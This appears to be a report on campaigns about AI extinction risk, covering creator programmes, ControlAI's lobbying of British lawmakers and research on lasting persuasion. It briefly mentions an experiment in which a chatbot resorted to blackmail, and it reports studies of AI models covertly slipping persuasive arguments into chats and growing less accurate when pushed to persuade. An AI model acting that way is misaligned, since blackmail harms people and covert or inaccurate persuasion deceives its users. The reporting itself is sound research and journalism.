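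Senator Sanders may be the best example of one concern leading to another. He has long criticised billionaires, and in April 2026 he followed his data-centre bill with a public forum on AI as an existential threat, where he called for countries to work together. But Soares and Yudkowsky had met him at MIRI's offices in February, so he is also an example of elite persuasion.

Coalition members who oppose the same things can still disagree about which compromises to accept. In *The Flood*, Leicht considers a possible bargain in which Congress would override state AI laws in return for narrow federal rules on AI safety. Leicht argues that child safety groups, unions and populists would never accept it, because they would lose the state laws and gain little that they care about. People worried mainly about extinction might want the bargain, but their allies could block it.

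Working in a coalition can also make campaigners vaguer about the risks that worry them. *Best practices already exist*, a post on the Alignment Forum, mentions about ten civil-society organisations that privately believed in extinction risk but signed a joint document that named no risks. A coalition may still be worth joining if its general demands, such as making companies liable for harm, would also reduce extinction risk. It will be much less useful for promoting a measure that only people worried about extinction want.

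### How the creator programmes work

Much of the new public campaigning goes through people who already make online videos. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that ControlAI's own YouTube channel received just over 8,000 views for all its videos in 2025 and 2026. One collaboration it paid for got 1.6 million views, and an episode it sponsored of SciShow, a popular science channel, got 1.8 million. SciShow's host, Hank Green, leans towards thinking it "silly to think AI would kill us", so a sponsor can evidently reach a creator's audience even if the creator doesn't share its view.

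The Future of Life Institute gives creators money through a digital media accelerator, which has funded 30 projects since 2025. The Frame Fellowship instead trained about a dozen experienced creators over eight weeks in early 2026, and required 60% of their output during the program to be about AI's effects on society. Their topics could include automation at work as well as catastrophe. One fellow, Janet Oganah, talks mainly about AI and jobs to an audience that is about 70% women and includes many people from the African diaspora. She might reach people who wouldn't watch a researcher's lecture.

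Plz Don't Kill Us, a bootcamp that MIRI partly funded, had looser rules about content. Transformer's article *Plz Don't Kill Us* reports that nearly 60 creators lived rent-free in a converted hotel in Berkeley in July 2026. Each had to post a video of at least 15 seconds by midnight every day or leave. AI safety experts and internet celebrities visited, but the organisers told the creators they needn't mention AI. The organisers hoped that some would build loyal audiences in their own way, and that a few might become famous enough to help in a future emergency.

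In October 2026 the Center for AI Safety announced three further initiatives for creators and the music industry. Its Team Human campaign, fronted by well-known YouTubers, asks people to sign a statement calling for a global slowdown through international agreements.

| Programme | Reported cost | Reported reach | Stated aim or measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI's sponsored videos | No figure | 1.6 million and 1.8 million views for two videos | Closing an "awareness gap" with the public |
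| Future of Life Institute's accelerator | Planned spending of $100,000 a month | 30 projects, with no total for views | More content on AI safety |
| Frame Fellowship | No figure | No total for views | Bringing AI safety to a mass audience through YouTube, TikTok and Instagram |
| Plz Don't Kill Us | No budget, but a mentor called it a "multi-million-dollar thing" | More than 6 million views for one video, though most creators had no big hit | More views per dollar than advertising, and lasting ties with successful creators |
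| Team Human | No figure | Creators with more than 300 million subscribers | Signatures to deliver to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels |

The reach figures aren't comparable. One person can subscribe to several of Team Human's creators, and most subscribers don't watch every video. Without knowing the bootcamp's budget, outsiders can't tell whether it got more views per dollar than advertising.

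### What the view counts leave out

A view shows that a video started playing, but little about what the viewer took from it. The bootcamp's most watched video was a joke about a woman running to hug her best friend. Another, by the science communicator Avisha NessAiver, got more than 6 million views and debunked misinformation about how much water data centres use. It probably left many people better informed, but it may also have reassured them about AI, or annoyed opponents of data centres whom the coalition would like to recruit.

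Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that his video about an experiment in which a chatbot resorted to blackmail did badly until he changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", a detail he had found deep in the research paper. The video went on to get 10 million views. The new title clearly made more people click, but the view count doesn't show whether they understood the experiment or believed it.

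MIRI recognises the problem. It wrote after its book came out that "the end goal is not media coverage", and planned to hire someone to measure which arguments worked. Its evidence at that point was mostly impressions, such as that meetings with policymakers had become more productive and that members of Congress said the book had influenced them. By mid-2026 MIRI could also cite a survey of people's views before and after a talk by Soares at Harvard. But people who choose to attend such a talk may be unusually open to its arguments, and the survey had no comparison group.

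Even people interested enough to watch a film's trailer may not go on to see the film. *The AI Doc* sold about 80,000 cinema tickets in its first ten days, more than a typical documentary sells in its whole run, according to its makers. That was about one ticket for every 70 views of the trailer.

Persuaded viewers also need something to do, especially if the aim is to make politicians notice. Sherman thinks campaigners need to convince people that they can make a difference, more than that superintelligence is bad. Many of the bootcamp's videos couldn't do that because they weren't about AI, and its organisers avoided political arguments. CJ the X, a video essayist who mentored there, suspected it would reach only people who already agreed with its founders unless it made a moral case, such as one against billionaires for the left or about family values for the right.

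Tax rules limit how much American charities can lobby, which gives them a legal reason for caution, but charities can still make requests of the public. Team Human's *#TeamHuman* asks for a postal code so that the Center for AI Safety can send each signature to the signer's representative. But signing takes less than a minute, so a lawmaker may reasonably doubt that the signer would change their vote over the issue.

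Although the bootcamp recruited many different creators, it did not produce many different messages. One organiser, Ronny Fernandez, said he would encourage anyone who wanted to argue against taking extinction risk seriously, but Transformer's reporter watched hundreds of the videos and saw none that made that argument. Bootcamp posters at a protest that month carried slogans such as "EVEN THE CEOs WILL DIE".

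The creators may simply have found the experts persuasive, but there were also other pressures towards agreement. Fernandez and his co-founder, the writer Aella, had chosen almost all of the creators, and nearly everyone the reporter asked had applied because of Aella. Fernandez admitted that people have an incentive to agree with organisers they think are cool. Whatever the cause, their agreement makes it easier for opponents to call the programme astroturfing. When asked about that charge, one creator conceded that the bootcamp met the technical definition.

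## The case for combining direct briefings with public campaigns

Many campaigners think they can have both broad reach and deep engagement, because a voter who watches a short video might then read a book, and a lawmaker might agree to a briefing because constituents have been writing in. They disagree about how to combine the two. Some would win attention first and explain later, while others would have different organisations do each. ControlAI gives the same blunt warning to the public and, in person, to as many lawmakers as it can.

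### Attention first, or a division of labour

Most people will give an unfamiliar subject a few minutes at most, and only if something about it worries them. Supporters of the attention-first approach conclude that the opening message should be short and alarming, with qualifications left until people want them. Some complain that AI safety specialists wasted the publicity around *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by hurrying to explain that the issue was more complicated than the title suggests.

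But most of the audience never reaches the second stage. Suppose a million people watch a thirty-second film and 2% of them go on to read a long article. The article can correct a wrong impression for those 20,000 people, but the other 980,000 keep the impression the film left. Judging by ticket sales for *The AI Doc*, 2% may be optimistic. The approach is therefore much easier to defend when the short message is accurate by itself. "Some of the scientists who developed this technology think it could kill everyone" is alarming but true, and it won't mislead people who hear nothing more.

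The second stage may need different people from the first, because few people are good at both making films and drafting laws. Separate organisations can also keep separate reputations, so officials who dislike a protest group may still take advice from a think tank, although Leicht doubts that opponents would respect the distinction.

The main drawback of dividing the work is that part of it may not get done. Video creators can win a large audience without mentioning AI, as some did at the Plz Don't Kill Us bootcamp. Think tanks meet officials, but some prefer to discuss less alarming risks. Each group can assume that another is telling lawmakers about the risk of extinction.

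### Alfour's argument that lawmakers have not been told

In *The Spectre Haunting the AI Safety Community* (2026), Gabriel Alfour, who devised ControlAI's strategy, describes influence as four steps: getting people's attention, informing them, persuading them to care and getting them to act. He thinks most AI policy organisations treat persuasion as the hard step, and so worry about looking respectable and about the Overton window, the range of ideas that politicians can discuss without seeming extreme.

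Alfour thinks persuasion is the easiest step because lawmakers, like everyone else, don't want to die. Most have never heard of superintelligence or the risk of extinction from it when ControlAI meets them. On this view, lawmakers lack awareness, and campaigners can raise it by asking for a meeting and saying what they believe.

The "spectre" of the title is the field's habit of finding respectable alternatives to doing this. A worried investor can put money into Anthropic, an engineer can test AI models for dangerous abilities, and a policy analyst can join a think tank that seldom mentions extinction. Alfour accepts that each choice is defensible, but thinks that together they meant the public and officials heard about the danger ten years late. He also argues on moral grounds that, whether or not candour works, someone who believes in extinction risk and works on AI policy is being dishonest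 if they don't make that belief abundantly clear.

Before it concentrated on extinction, ControlAI ran short campaigns to get its funding started. They covered an AI safety summit, the European Union's AI Act and deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio of real people. In the discussion under the post, Habryka, who had also defended caution towards journalists, called the deepfakes campaign misleading and suspected that its real purpose was to slow AI down. Alfour denied that it was misleading. After these campaigns, ControlAI raised money to focus on superintelligence. It began with traditional methods, and Alfour says their effects were hard to judge. He says results improved noticeably only when it switched to telling lawmakers about extinction risk directly.

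Another commenter argued that information might be enough to get a vague statement signed, but that lawmakers would have to accept the whole argument before passing a law that stops companies from making a great deal of money. ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, comes close to agreeing, writing that countries won't bear the real costs of preventing superintelligence without "genuine understanding and conviction" (Miotti, 2026).

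ControlAI's results also suggest that persuasion takes some work, since about half of the lawmakers it briefs don't sign its statement. Some may have refused for other reasons, such as holding a post that obliges them to follow government policy. Alfour could still be right that ignorance was the first obstacle, but lawmakers may remain unconvinced even after a briefing.

### How ControlAI recruits lawmakers

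ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* proposes that campaigners design policies against superintelligence, then inform every relevant person in the democratic process and ask each to take a public position. The policies include a ban on deliberately developing superintelligence and a licensing system for advanced AI. ControlAI says any citizen or organisation can carry out the plan.

In Britain, ControlAI's staff email lawmakers they have never met and ask for a meeting. They explain the risk, in person or online, and ask the lawmaker to sign a statement. Later they encourage signatories to speak publicly and act in Parliament. Ben Lake, a Welsh MP, met ControlAI, signed the statement, gave a speech on the dangers of superintelligence and then co-sponsored an amendment to a government bill.

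The campaign began in December 2024 with no parliamentary contacts. In less than three months it had more than 20 supporters, over a third of the lawmakers it had briefed. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lgonza and a co-author report that by 5 May 2026 about three staff had held more than 160 meetings and 125 lawmakers had signed. Of these, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, so about 7% of MPs had signed. The other 32 sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

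Of the lawmakers ControlAI met who didn't already support its campaign, 48.5% signed after the meeting. Even if each of the 160 meetings had been with a different undecided lawmaker, that rate would have produced only about 78 signatures, so at least 47 of the 125 signatories must have signed by email or before their meeting began. The lawmakers who accepted a meeting were also probably more receptive than those who ignored the email, so ControlAI can't expect to persuade half of Parliament this way.

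The statement is milder than the plan. Signatories note that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company leaders have called the risk of extinction a global priority, and warn that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security. They ask the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems, but the statement doesn't mention a ban. A lawmaker who thinks extinction very unlikely could still sign it. ControlAI says its staff speak bluntly in the briefings, but a signature shows agreement only with the statement's text.

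ControlAI has run a public campaign alongside the briefings. By January 2026 it had collaborated on 14 videos with creators who had more than 20 million subscribers in total. Its website helps people write to their representatives. Miotti reports that more than 30,000 people had used ControlAI's tools to send over 160,000 messages to American and British lawmakers.

British subscribers to ControlAI's mailing list sent only a little over 10,000 emails. lgonza and their co-author estimate that these led directly to between five and ten of the 125 signatures. The British results are therefore good evidence that briefings can recruit lawmakers, but weak evidence that adding a public campaign helps. The emails may also have made some lawmakers more willing to accept a meeting, which the estimate would not count. ControlAI could test this by asking supporters in a randomly chosen half of constituencies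 to write to their MP before its staff do.

### What the signatures have led to

The House of Lords held two debates on superintelligence in January 2026, and ControlAI credits its campaign with both. On 8 January, one peer urged the government to recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent its development in Britain and seek an international ban (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

Other peers were less worried. According to Parallel Parliament, the Conservative Lord Ranger told the House on 3 February that most experts expected artificial general intelligence between 2040 and 2045, if at all. He then asked what the government was doing to help small AI businesses.

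In March the Labour MP Alex Sobel tabled amendment NC12 to a cyber-security bill, with ControlAI's help and eleven co-sponsors from several parties. It would have allowed the government to take powers to shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency that threatened catastrophe, and required reports on the possible causes of such emergencies, including superintelligent AI. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* suggested that the amendment's definition of superintelligence could be the first in any law.

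MPs debated the amendment, NC12, but didn't vote on it. On 16 June they voted on three other proposed changes to the bill and rejected them all, as recorded in Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. The Commons then passed the bill without a formal vote.

Sobel returned in September with a bill to ban superintelligence. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* reports that ControlAI drafted the bill and that such bills very rarely become law because Parliament gives them so little time. Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, to support the ban and to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek an international agreement. The signatories included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No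 10 says no*). The government declined to back the bill, though it was considering narrower action on risks to national security (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*).

The letter is probably the best evidence so far for Alfour's approach, which is to get lawmakers to take a series of public steps, each harder than the one before. Supporting a ban that the government opposes is much harder than supporting regulation it has promised. In May, ControlAI had 93 signatories at Westminster. If most of the letter's signatories were among them, a large share of ControlAI's supporters had moved from backing regulation to backing a ban in a few months.

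The government's own position was less clear. In October, Breese (2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*) described the government as struggling to agree on how far AI rules should go and which risks they should cover. On 30 November, Burnham warned that AI could develop faster than humans can control it (PoliticsHome, 2026, *Andy Burnham Warns AI Could Grow Faster Than We Can Control It*). ControlAI had briefed the Prime Minister's office by May, but prime ministers hear about AI from many people, so the warning is weak evidence of ControlAI's influence.

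### Eight other British campaigns

To judge whether 125 signatures is a lot, lgonza and the co-author compared ControlAI with eight other campaigns.

| Campaign | Who signed up | Time taken | Staff working on Parliament | What it asked for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 lawmakers | 16 months | About 3 | Signing a statement on AI regulation |
| Zero Hour | 246 lawmakers | 5.5 years | 1–2 | Support for a climate and nature bill |
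| People's Pledge | 87 MPs | 12 months | 3–5 | Support for a referendum on the European Union |
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | 10–20 | Signing a motion for a climate law |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group | About 50 lawmakers | 3 years | No formal staff | Signing open letters against net-zero policies |
| Conservative Environment Network | More than 130 MPs at its peak | 15 years | 3–5 | Agreement with broad environmental principles |
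| Results UK | More than 375 lawmakers | 40 years | 6–8 | Joining cross-party groups |
| Palestine Solidarity Campaign | 1,152 local councillors | 2 months | 1–3 | Signing an online pledge |
| Greenpeace's Climate Vote | 223,737 voters | 12 months | Unknown | A voter's pledge |

They conclude that ControlAI's campaign is among the fastest and most efficient in recent British politics. Its lead mostly disappears if only MPs are counted. ControlAI recruited about 35 MPs a year. Zero Hour matched that rate, recruiting 192 in five and a half years, while the People's Pledge recruited 87 a year and the Big Ask about 118. ControlAI gained roughly 31 lawmakers of all kinds per employee per year. Zero Hour gained between 22 and 45, depending on whether one or two employees did the work, though it also had help from over 75,000 registered supporters.

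ControlAI started with a much less familiar subject than Zero Hour or the People's Pledge. Before Zero Hour began, Parliament had already passed a climate law, adopted a net-zero target and declared a climate emergency. Before the People's Pledge launched, a YouGov poll had found 61% support for a referendum, and Boris Johnson signed the pledge within ten days of its launch. When ControlAI began, only one sitting legislator anywhere, the American congressman Ted Lieu, had signed a statement on extinction risk from AI. But signatures can be easier to get on an unfamiliar subject, because the parties haven't yet told their members what to think about it.

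The commitments aren't equal either. The comparison rates ControlAI's request as highly demanding, like Zero Hour's, although Zero Hour asked lawmakers to back a particular bill. A commenter on Alfour's post counted 35 MPs among the signatories at that time and noted that 33 had signed a motion about the dangers of chatbots that same month. The commenter then searched for what five of the 35 had said about AI. Only Lake had spoken about superintelligence. For the others, the commenter found either nothing or remarks on subjects such as deepfakes and data centres. Five is a tiny sample, but following what signatories do afterwards is a better test than counting them.

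Alfour replied that the post wasn't meant to assess ControlAI's impact. He said he was showing that experts were wrong to tell ControlAI that politicians couldn't hear about extinction at all. The signatures do show that the experts were wrong, but not that briefing lawmakers does more good than the technical work and cautious policy advice he criticises.

The comparison isn't independent. It was written by two members of Torchbearer Community, a group that works with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff helped found. ControlAI also commented on a draft and supplied much of the information about its campaign. The two writers disclose all this, and they compared ControlAI with well-known and fairly successful campaigns, which should make it look less impressive. However, they also say that giving ControlAI more money is likely to be among the most cost-effective ways to reduce extinction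 risk. A count of signatures can't support that claim without estimates of how likely the signatures are to produce a law and how much that law would reduce the risk.

The Big Ask is the most encouraging precedent for combining the two strategies. Friends of the Earth launched it in May 2005 with the singer Thom Yorke. About 200,000 people wrote to their MPs, more than 100 organisations joined the wider coalition, and 412 MPs, or 64% of the Commons, signed a motion calling for a climate law. Such motions are easy to sign and not binding, but the government announced a climate bill 18 months after the launch, and it became law in November 2008.

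Friends of the Earth got far more action from its supporters than Greenpeace did in 2023, perhaps because writing to an MP was the main thing it asked of them. Greenpeace knocked on 50,000 doors and gathered 223,737 pledges, but generated only 10,315 emails to candidates. ControlAI's British subscribers have sent about as many. Friends of the Earth's campaign, The Big Ask, also had advantages that ControlAI lacks. Most people already accepted that climate change was a problem, and Friends of the Earth had at least 120 staff.

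A British government with a majority usually decides which bills become law, but ControlAI has had little contact with ministers. lgonza and a co-author found records of about one ministerial meeting with ControlAI between October 2024 and December 2025, compared with 530 meetings about AI with the industry and its supporters. This is partly because ControlAI chose to focus on backbenchers, and ministers have ordinary reasons to meet companies. But at the department responsible for AI, Google and its subsidiary DeepMind had 37 meetings, while everyone from outside the industry had 28 combined.

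## Do mass messages or long conversations change minds for longer?

ControlAI's 125 signatures can't show whether the lawmakers who signed will still agree in a year. Randomised experiments can test how long a change of opinion lasts, though most of them concern election candidates, immigration or prejudice. In these experiments, the effects of short advertisements usually fade within days or weeks. Some conversations have small effects that last for months, but many have no effect.

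### Advertising and campaign contact

Early in 2006, the campaign to re-elect Rick Perry as governor of Texas let researchers choose at random when its television advertisements would start in 18 media markets and how often they would run. Interviewers telephoned about 1,000 registered voters a day. Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues (2011), in *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?*, reported strong but short-lived effects. According to *The Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads*, a summary by J-PAL, a network of researchers who run randomised trials, Perry's standing rose by 4.73 percentage points in the weeks when the advertisements ran, and the gain had disappeared a week later. At full volume, the advertisements cost about $3 million a week, or less than $5 for each voter temporarily persuaded.

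Gerber and colleagues think the advertisements worked mainly by priming, which temporarily brings certain thoughts to mind. If viewers had instead revised their overall judgement of Perry, they should have kept the new judgement even after forgetting the advertisement.

Perry's main advertisement was mostly scenery and state pride, so the effect of one that made an argument about policy might last longer. *“Outside Lobbying” over the Airwaves* (Kalla and Broockman, 2021) tested four such advertisements, on immigration and on protecting transgender people from discrimination. The researchers randomly assigned 31,404 voters to three weeks of advertising on one subject or the other, then surveyed some while the advertisements were running and others one or three days after they stopped. Three of the advertisements hardly changed opinion, and the effect of the fourth disappeared within a day.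 Voters still remembered the advertisements and had learned a fact from one of them.

Even if political advertisements have little effect on average, a few could work very well. To check, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 presidential campaign on 34,000 people in 59 experiments. The comparison group watched a car insurance advertisement. On average, the political advertisements moved opinion of a candidate by 0.05 points on a five-point scale and voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, though the latter could be due to chance. Attacks worked about as well as praise, and Democrats, Republicans and independents responded about equally. People answered right after watching, when the effect should be largest. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) likewise found that online advertisements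 shown more than 1.1 million times had little effect on how precincts voted.

Personal contact doesn't necessarily do better. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combines 40 earlier field experiments on mail, phone calls, canvassing and advertising, and adds nine new ones on doorstep canvassing. In the earlier experiments, contact during the last two months of a general election persuaded about one voter in 800, which is practically zero. The nine new experiments also found an average effect of zero. Contact long before the election moved opinion by about two points when researchers measured it immediately, but the effect was gone when they measured again later.

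Kalla and Broockman argue that by election day most voters know each candidate's party and have heard the arguments they care about. Campaigns did better on ballot measures, where voters decide a policy question without party labels on the ballot. The average effect there was 3.2 points, and about half of the estimates came from experiments with mail. A short message can therefore change votes when people have less information, especially if it arrives shortly before they decide, but campaigners on technology risk seldom know when the decision will come.

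### What news coverage changes

News coverage might affect what people talk about more than what they think. *How the news media activate public expression and influence national agendas* (King, Schneer and White, 2017) reports 35 experiments on subjects such as immigration, climate and jobs. In each one, a group of mostly small American news outlets, usually about three, agreed to publish articles on the chosen subject in a randomly picked week.

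Over the week, the articles led to 13,166 extra social media posts in the broad policy area. King and colleagues call this a 62.7% increase, but they compare a whole week's extra posts with the total for one average day. Compared with a normal week, the increase was about 10%. The effect had mostly gone by the sixth day. The balance of opinion in the posts also moved 2.3 percentage points towards the articles' position. Some people may have changed their minds, or people who already agreed may have become more willing to say so.

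In *Experimental Evidence on the (Limited) Influence of Reputable Media Outlets*, Anand, King and colleagues (2025) measured readers' views directly. They worked with Focus Online, a large German news site, and randomly showed participants true or false versions of stories about crime, the economy, the environment and gender equality. The stories participants saw strongly affected what they believed the facts to be, but had almost no effect on their political attitudes or the policies they wanted, at least in the short term. For instance, readers could learn that crime was falling without changing their minds about what the government should do.

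These results are more useful to campaigners who want to raise salience than to those who want to change attitudes. But a burst of discussion that lasts less than a week won't put AI among voters' top priorities, so a campaign would have to keep generating news.

### Conversations at the door

Deep canvassing is a doorstep conversation in which canvasser and voter exchange personal stories without judgement. Broockman and Kalla's 2016 study tested whether it reduced prejudice against transgender people in South Florida. Among 501 voters, it reduced prejudice by a standardised effect of d = 0.16, and the reduction lasted at least three months. The conversations contained arguments and information as well as stories, so the study couldn't show which of these reduced prejudice.

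*Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation* (Kalla and Broockman, 2019) reports three experiments in which 230 canvassers spoke to 6,869 voters in seven places. The first experiment, about immigrants living in the United States without permission, compared two versions of the conversation. In both, canvassers asked for the voter's view, corrected common misconceptions and argued for more welcoming policies. In the full version, they also talked about immigrants they knew and asked voters about a time someone had shown them compassion when they really needed it.

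The version with arguments alone had no detectable effect. The full version had an effect of d = 0.08 across surveys held about a week, a month and three to six months later. By the bell-curve calculation used earlier for the AI video, the average voter in the full group would be above about 53% of the comparison group. Strong support for giving legal status to immigrants who arrived as children and finished high school in America rose by 4.7 percentage points. These figures include people who opened the door but soon ended the conversation. Among those who properly began the conversation, the effect was d = 0.12.

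Kalla and Broockman argue that people resist arguments partly because admitting they were wrong threatens their self-image. A story seems less like an attempt to manipulate them, and a canvasser who listens without criticism gives them less to defend. This explanation is uncertain because the full conversations lasted about 11 minutes and the others about five, so the extra time alone could have made a difference. However, the second experiment found no advantage in longer conversations.

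The effect doesn't always last. A trial in *Can Deep Canvassing Promote Anti-Carceral Attitudes?* (2025) used similar conversations to build support for putting fewer people in jail. Support was higher a week later, but much of the effect was gone after six months or after people heard a message from the other side. Campaigners on a contested issue are likely to face such messages.

### Long articles and deliberation

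Campaigners can also make a detailed argument without a conversation. In *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*, Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018) gave members of the public and elites one of five newspaper opinion articles. The articles moved readers' views by about half a point on a seven-point scale, and the effect lasted at least a month. Like a book, an opinion article can take a detailed argument to many people, though newspaper readers can skip it more easily than people in the experiment could.

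Deliberative polls involve much deeper engagement. Organisers survey a random sample of the public, then give the participants balanced briefing material and several days to discuss the subject in small groups and question experts. Afterwards they repeat the survey. One such poll, America in One Room, brought together more than 500 registered voters for a long weekend in 2019. James Fishkin and colleagues report in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* that participants still differed from a comparison group in how they intended to vote about a year later. This effect lasted longer than any doorstep effect described above, but the event required a weekend of each person's time, plus travel and a hotel stay.

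A campaign can't use a deliberative poll the way it uses an advertisement, because the participants hear both sides and may decide against the campaign. But if they came to favour strict rules on AI, lawmakers would have good reason to take notice, since the participants would be ordinary people who had heard the opposing case.

### Conversations with AI

Chatbots can hold long conversations with almost any number of people at once. In a 2024 experiment, Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. An AI model then responded to each person's reasons. Belief in the theory fell by about a fifth on average, and the reduction was still present two months later. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, cite an average reduction of 0.45 standard deviations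 across nine trials of AI conversations about conspiracy theories.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of the subject. In it, 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 AI models about one of 707 political issues, typically for about nine minutes. A conversation with GPT-4o moved opinion by roughly 10 points on a 100-point scale, compared with about 7 for a 200-word message by the same model. The conversation was 41% more persuasive, but the message had most of the same effect in a small fraction of the time. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the conversation's effect remained, but this doesn't show whether the message's effect would have faded faster.

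The researchers told the models to use different methods of persuasion. Giving plenty of facts and evidence worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when models were told simply to be as persuasive as possible. Models that imitated deep canvassing did worse than those with the simple instruction. This seems to contradict the doorstep experiment, in which arguments alone had no effect. The reason may be that a chatbot has no experiences of its own to share, or that people find it easier to change their minds about an ordinary policy question than to admit to a prejudice. The researchers also compared the methods immediately after the conversation, so deep canvassing might have done better months later.

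Making the models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When one version of GPT-4o was told to rely on facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. With the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions, conversations contained about 22 factual claims, of which 30% were inaccurate. The average across all conversations was under six claims, with 16% inaccurate. A campaign that judged its chatbot only by how many minds it changed could therefore spread errors even in long conversations, the safest format according to Vaughan's fidelity model.

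The errors don't seem to be what persuades people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, it became less accurate and no more persuasive. So a campaign could check its chatbot's facts without necessarily losing much of its persuasive effect. The study's models are also well out of date, and newer ones may make fewer mistakes.

Velez and colleagues also had people discuss social media with a chatbot that either praised it or gave a balanced view. Three weeks later, about 60% of the difference between the groups remained.

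| Type of contact | First measurement | Later measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Television advertisements for a governor (Gerber and colleagues) | 4.7 percentage points | Nothing a week later |
| Television advertisements on issues (Kalla and Broockman) | A short-lived effect from one advertisement in four | Nothing a day later |
| Opinion articles (Coppock, Ekins and Kirby) | About 0.5 points on a seven-point scale | Still present after a month |
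| Doorstep conversations with stories, effect on policy views (Kalla and Broockman) | d = 0.11 after about a week | d = 0.08 after three to six months |
| AI conversations about politics (Hackenburg and colleagues) | About 10 points on a 100-point scale | 36–42% of the effect after a month |
| AI conversations about social media (Velez and colleagues) | d = 0.17 | d = 0.10 after three weeks |

The effect sizes in different rows aren't comparable, but the share of each effect that remained roughly shows how well it lasted. The detailed formats did better. However, the studies differed in subject as well as format, and none of them followed people for months after both a short advertisement and a long conversation on the same issue. The opinion articles suggest that a full argument can have a lasting effect even if readers have nobody to discuss it with.

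### Can depth be scaled?

Deep canvassing takes a lot of labour. In Kalla and Broockman's experiments, each canvasser spoke to about 30 voters on average. The organisations spent about two months preparing for the first experiment, in which canvassers reached only 30% of the people on their list.

J-PAL points out that a five-point shift among Texas's 14 million voters means persuading 700,000 people. If each doorstep conversation raised support by 4.7 percentage points, a campaign would need nearly 15 million conversations to reach that total, more than the number of voters in the state. At 11 minutes each, the conversations alone would take 2.7 million hours. Deep canvassing is more practical in a small town or a close local vote, where a few hundred supporters can decide the result.

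Cheaper versions of these conversations can still work. In the second of Kalla and Broockman's experiments, canvassers showed voters a video of other people's stories instead of exchanging stories with them, and the effect was the same as when they did both. The third experiment replaced doorstep conversations with phone calls, and the effect fell to d = 0.04. Much of that drop came from people ending the call early. Among those who properly began the conversation, the effect was d = 0.08.

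AI could remove most of the labour. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that AI was more persuasive than both ordinary people and elite competitive debaters. The contest was in writing, which suits a chatbot better than a canvasser used to talking in person. Even so, a campaign that can't afford thousands of skilled canvassers may soon be able to afford a chatbot that argues at least as well.

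The campaign would still have to get people to start the conversation. Velez and colleagues asked 3,160 voters to use a specially built chatbot over several months. For one group, the chatbot spent eight weeks slipping in arguments against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject arose naturally. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation at the end. The eight weeks of arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations and the one conversation by 0.36, though the researchers measured the second effect immediately after the conversation. The effects were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points of support for a $1,500 monthly payment.

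The hints were rare, and four in ten people in the group never saw one, even though the researchers paid people to have at least ten conversations a week and changed the app to encourage talk about the economy. But rarity doesn't fully explain the result, because people whose habits exposed them to more hints weren't persuaded more. Several brief mentions were not as persuasive as one proper discussion. People in this group were also more likely to think the chatbot was biased and less willing to recommend it, so a campaign that tried this could damage its reputation for very little gain.

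A campaign can avoid that problem by offering an openly persuasive chatbot, but it would then have to attract users through advertising, news or video. Those users would probably be more interested in the subject than the paid participants in these experiments, and some would already agree with the campaign.

### Why an unfamiliar risk may be different

Unlike voters in a presidential election, most people have no party label to guide them on extinction risk from AI and haven't heard months of argument about it. In that way the issue resembles a ballot measure, so a short message might work better than the experiments on candidates suggest. It also resembles the early months of an election, when a message can work well until the other side starts to advertise, and AI companies and their investors can pay for a great deal of advertising.

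The results on prejudice are also hard to apply to superintelligence, because nobody has lived through its arrival, whereas most people can remember needing compassion. A canvasser could ask about a time when a computer system made an unfair decision and nobody would correct it. That might lead to a good conversation about AI companies or automation, but the experience is only distantly related to human extinction.

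Arguments may do better on AI risk than they did on immigration, because few people's self-image depends on believing that AI is safe. For most people, the main obstacle may be that they have never heard the case or don't believe it, and facts can help with both. But for people who build AI, accepting the argument could mean admitting that their life's work is dangerous, so campaigners who want to persuade engineers and company leaders may have more to learn from deep canvassing than those who address the public.

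Climate change is closer to AI risk than immigration is, since it also involves scientific claims about future harm. The Journalist's Resource, which summarises research for reporters, describes a study in which advertisements increased Republicans' belief in global warming and concern about it, but the researchers didn't measure how long the change lasted. In *Consensus Messaging Shifts Beliefs About Climate Change in a Field Experiment* (2026), research assistants had brief doorstep conversations about climate change with 158 Americans, too few to estimate a small effect precisely.

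The Canadian campaign group Neighbours United tried deep canvassing in Trail, British Columbia, to win support for a local switch to renewable energy. Its canvassers completed 796 full conversations in about two years, and 506 people added their names in support. The group reports that 40.1% of the people who could change their minds did so. That figure isn't measured against similar people who had no conversation, so it isn't comparable with the effects measured in the experiments. Climate change had been a familiar political issue for decades, so these results are an uncertain guide to AI.

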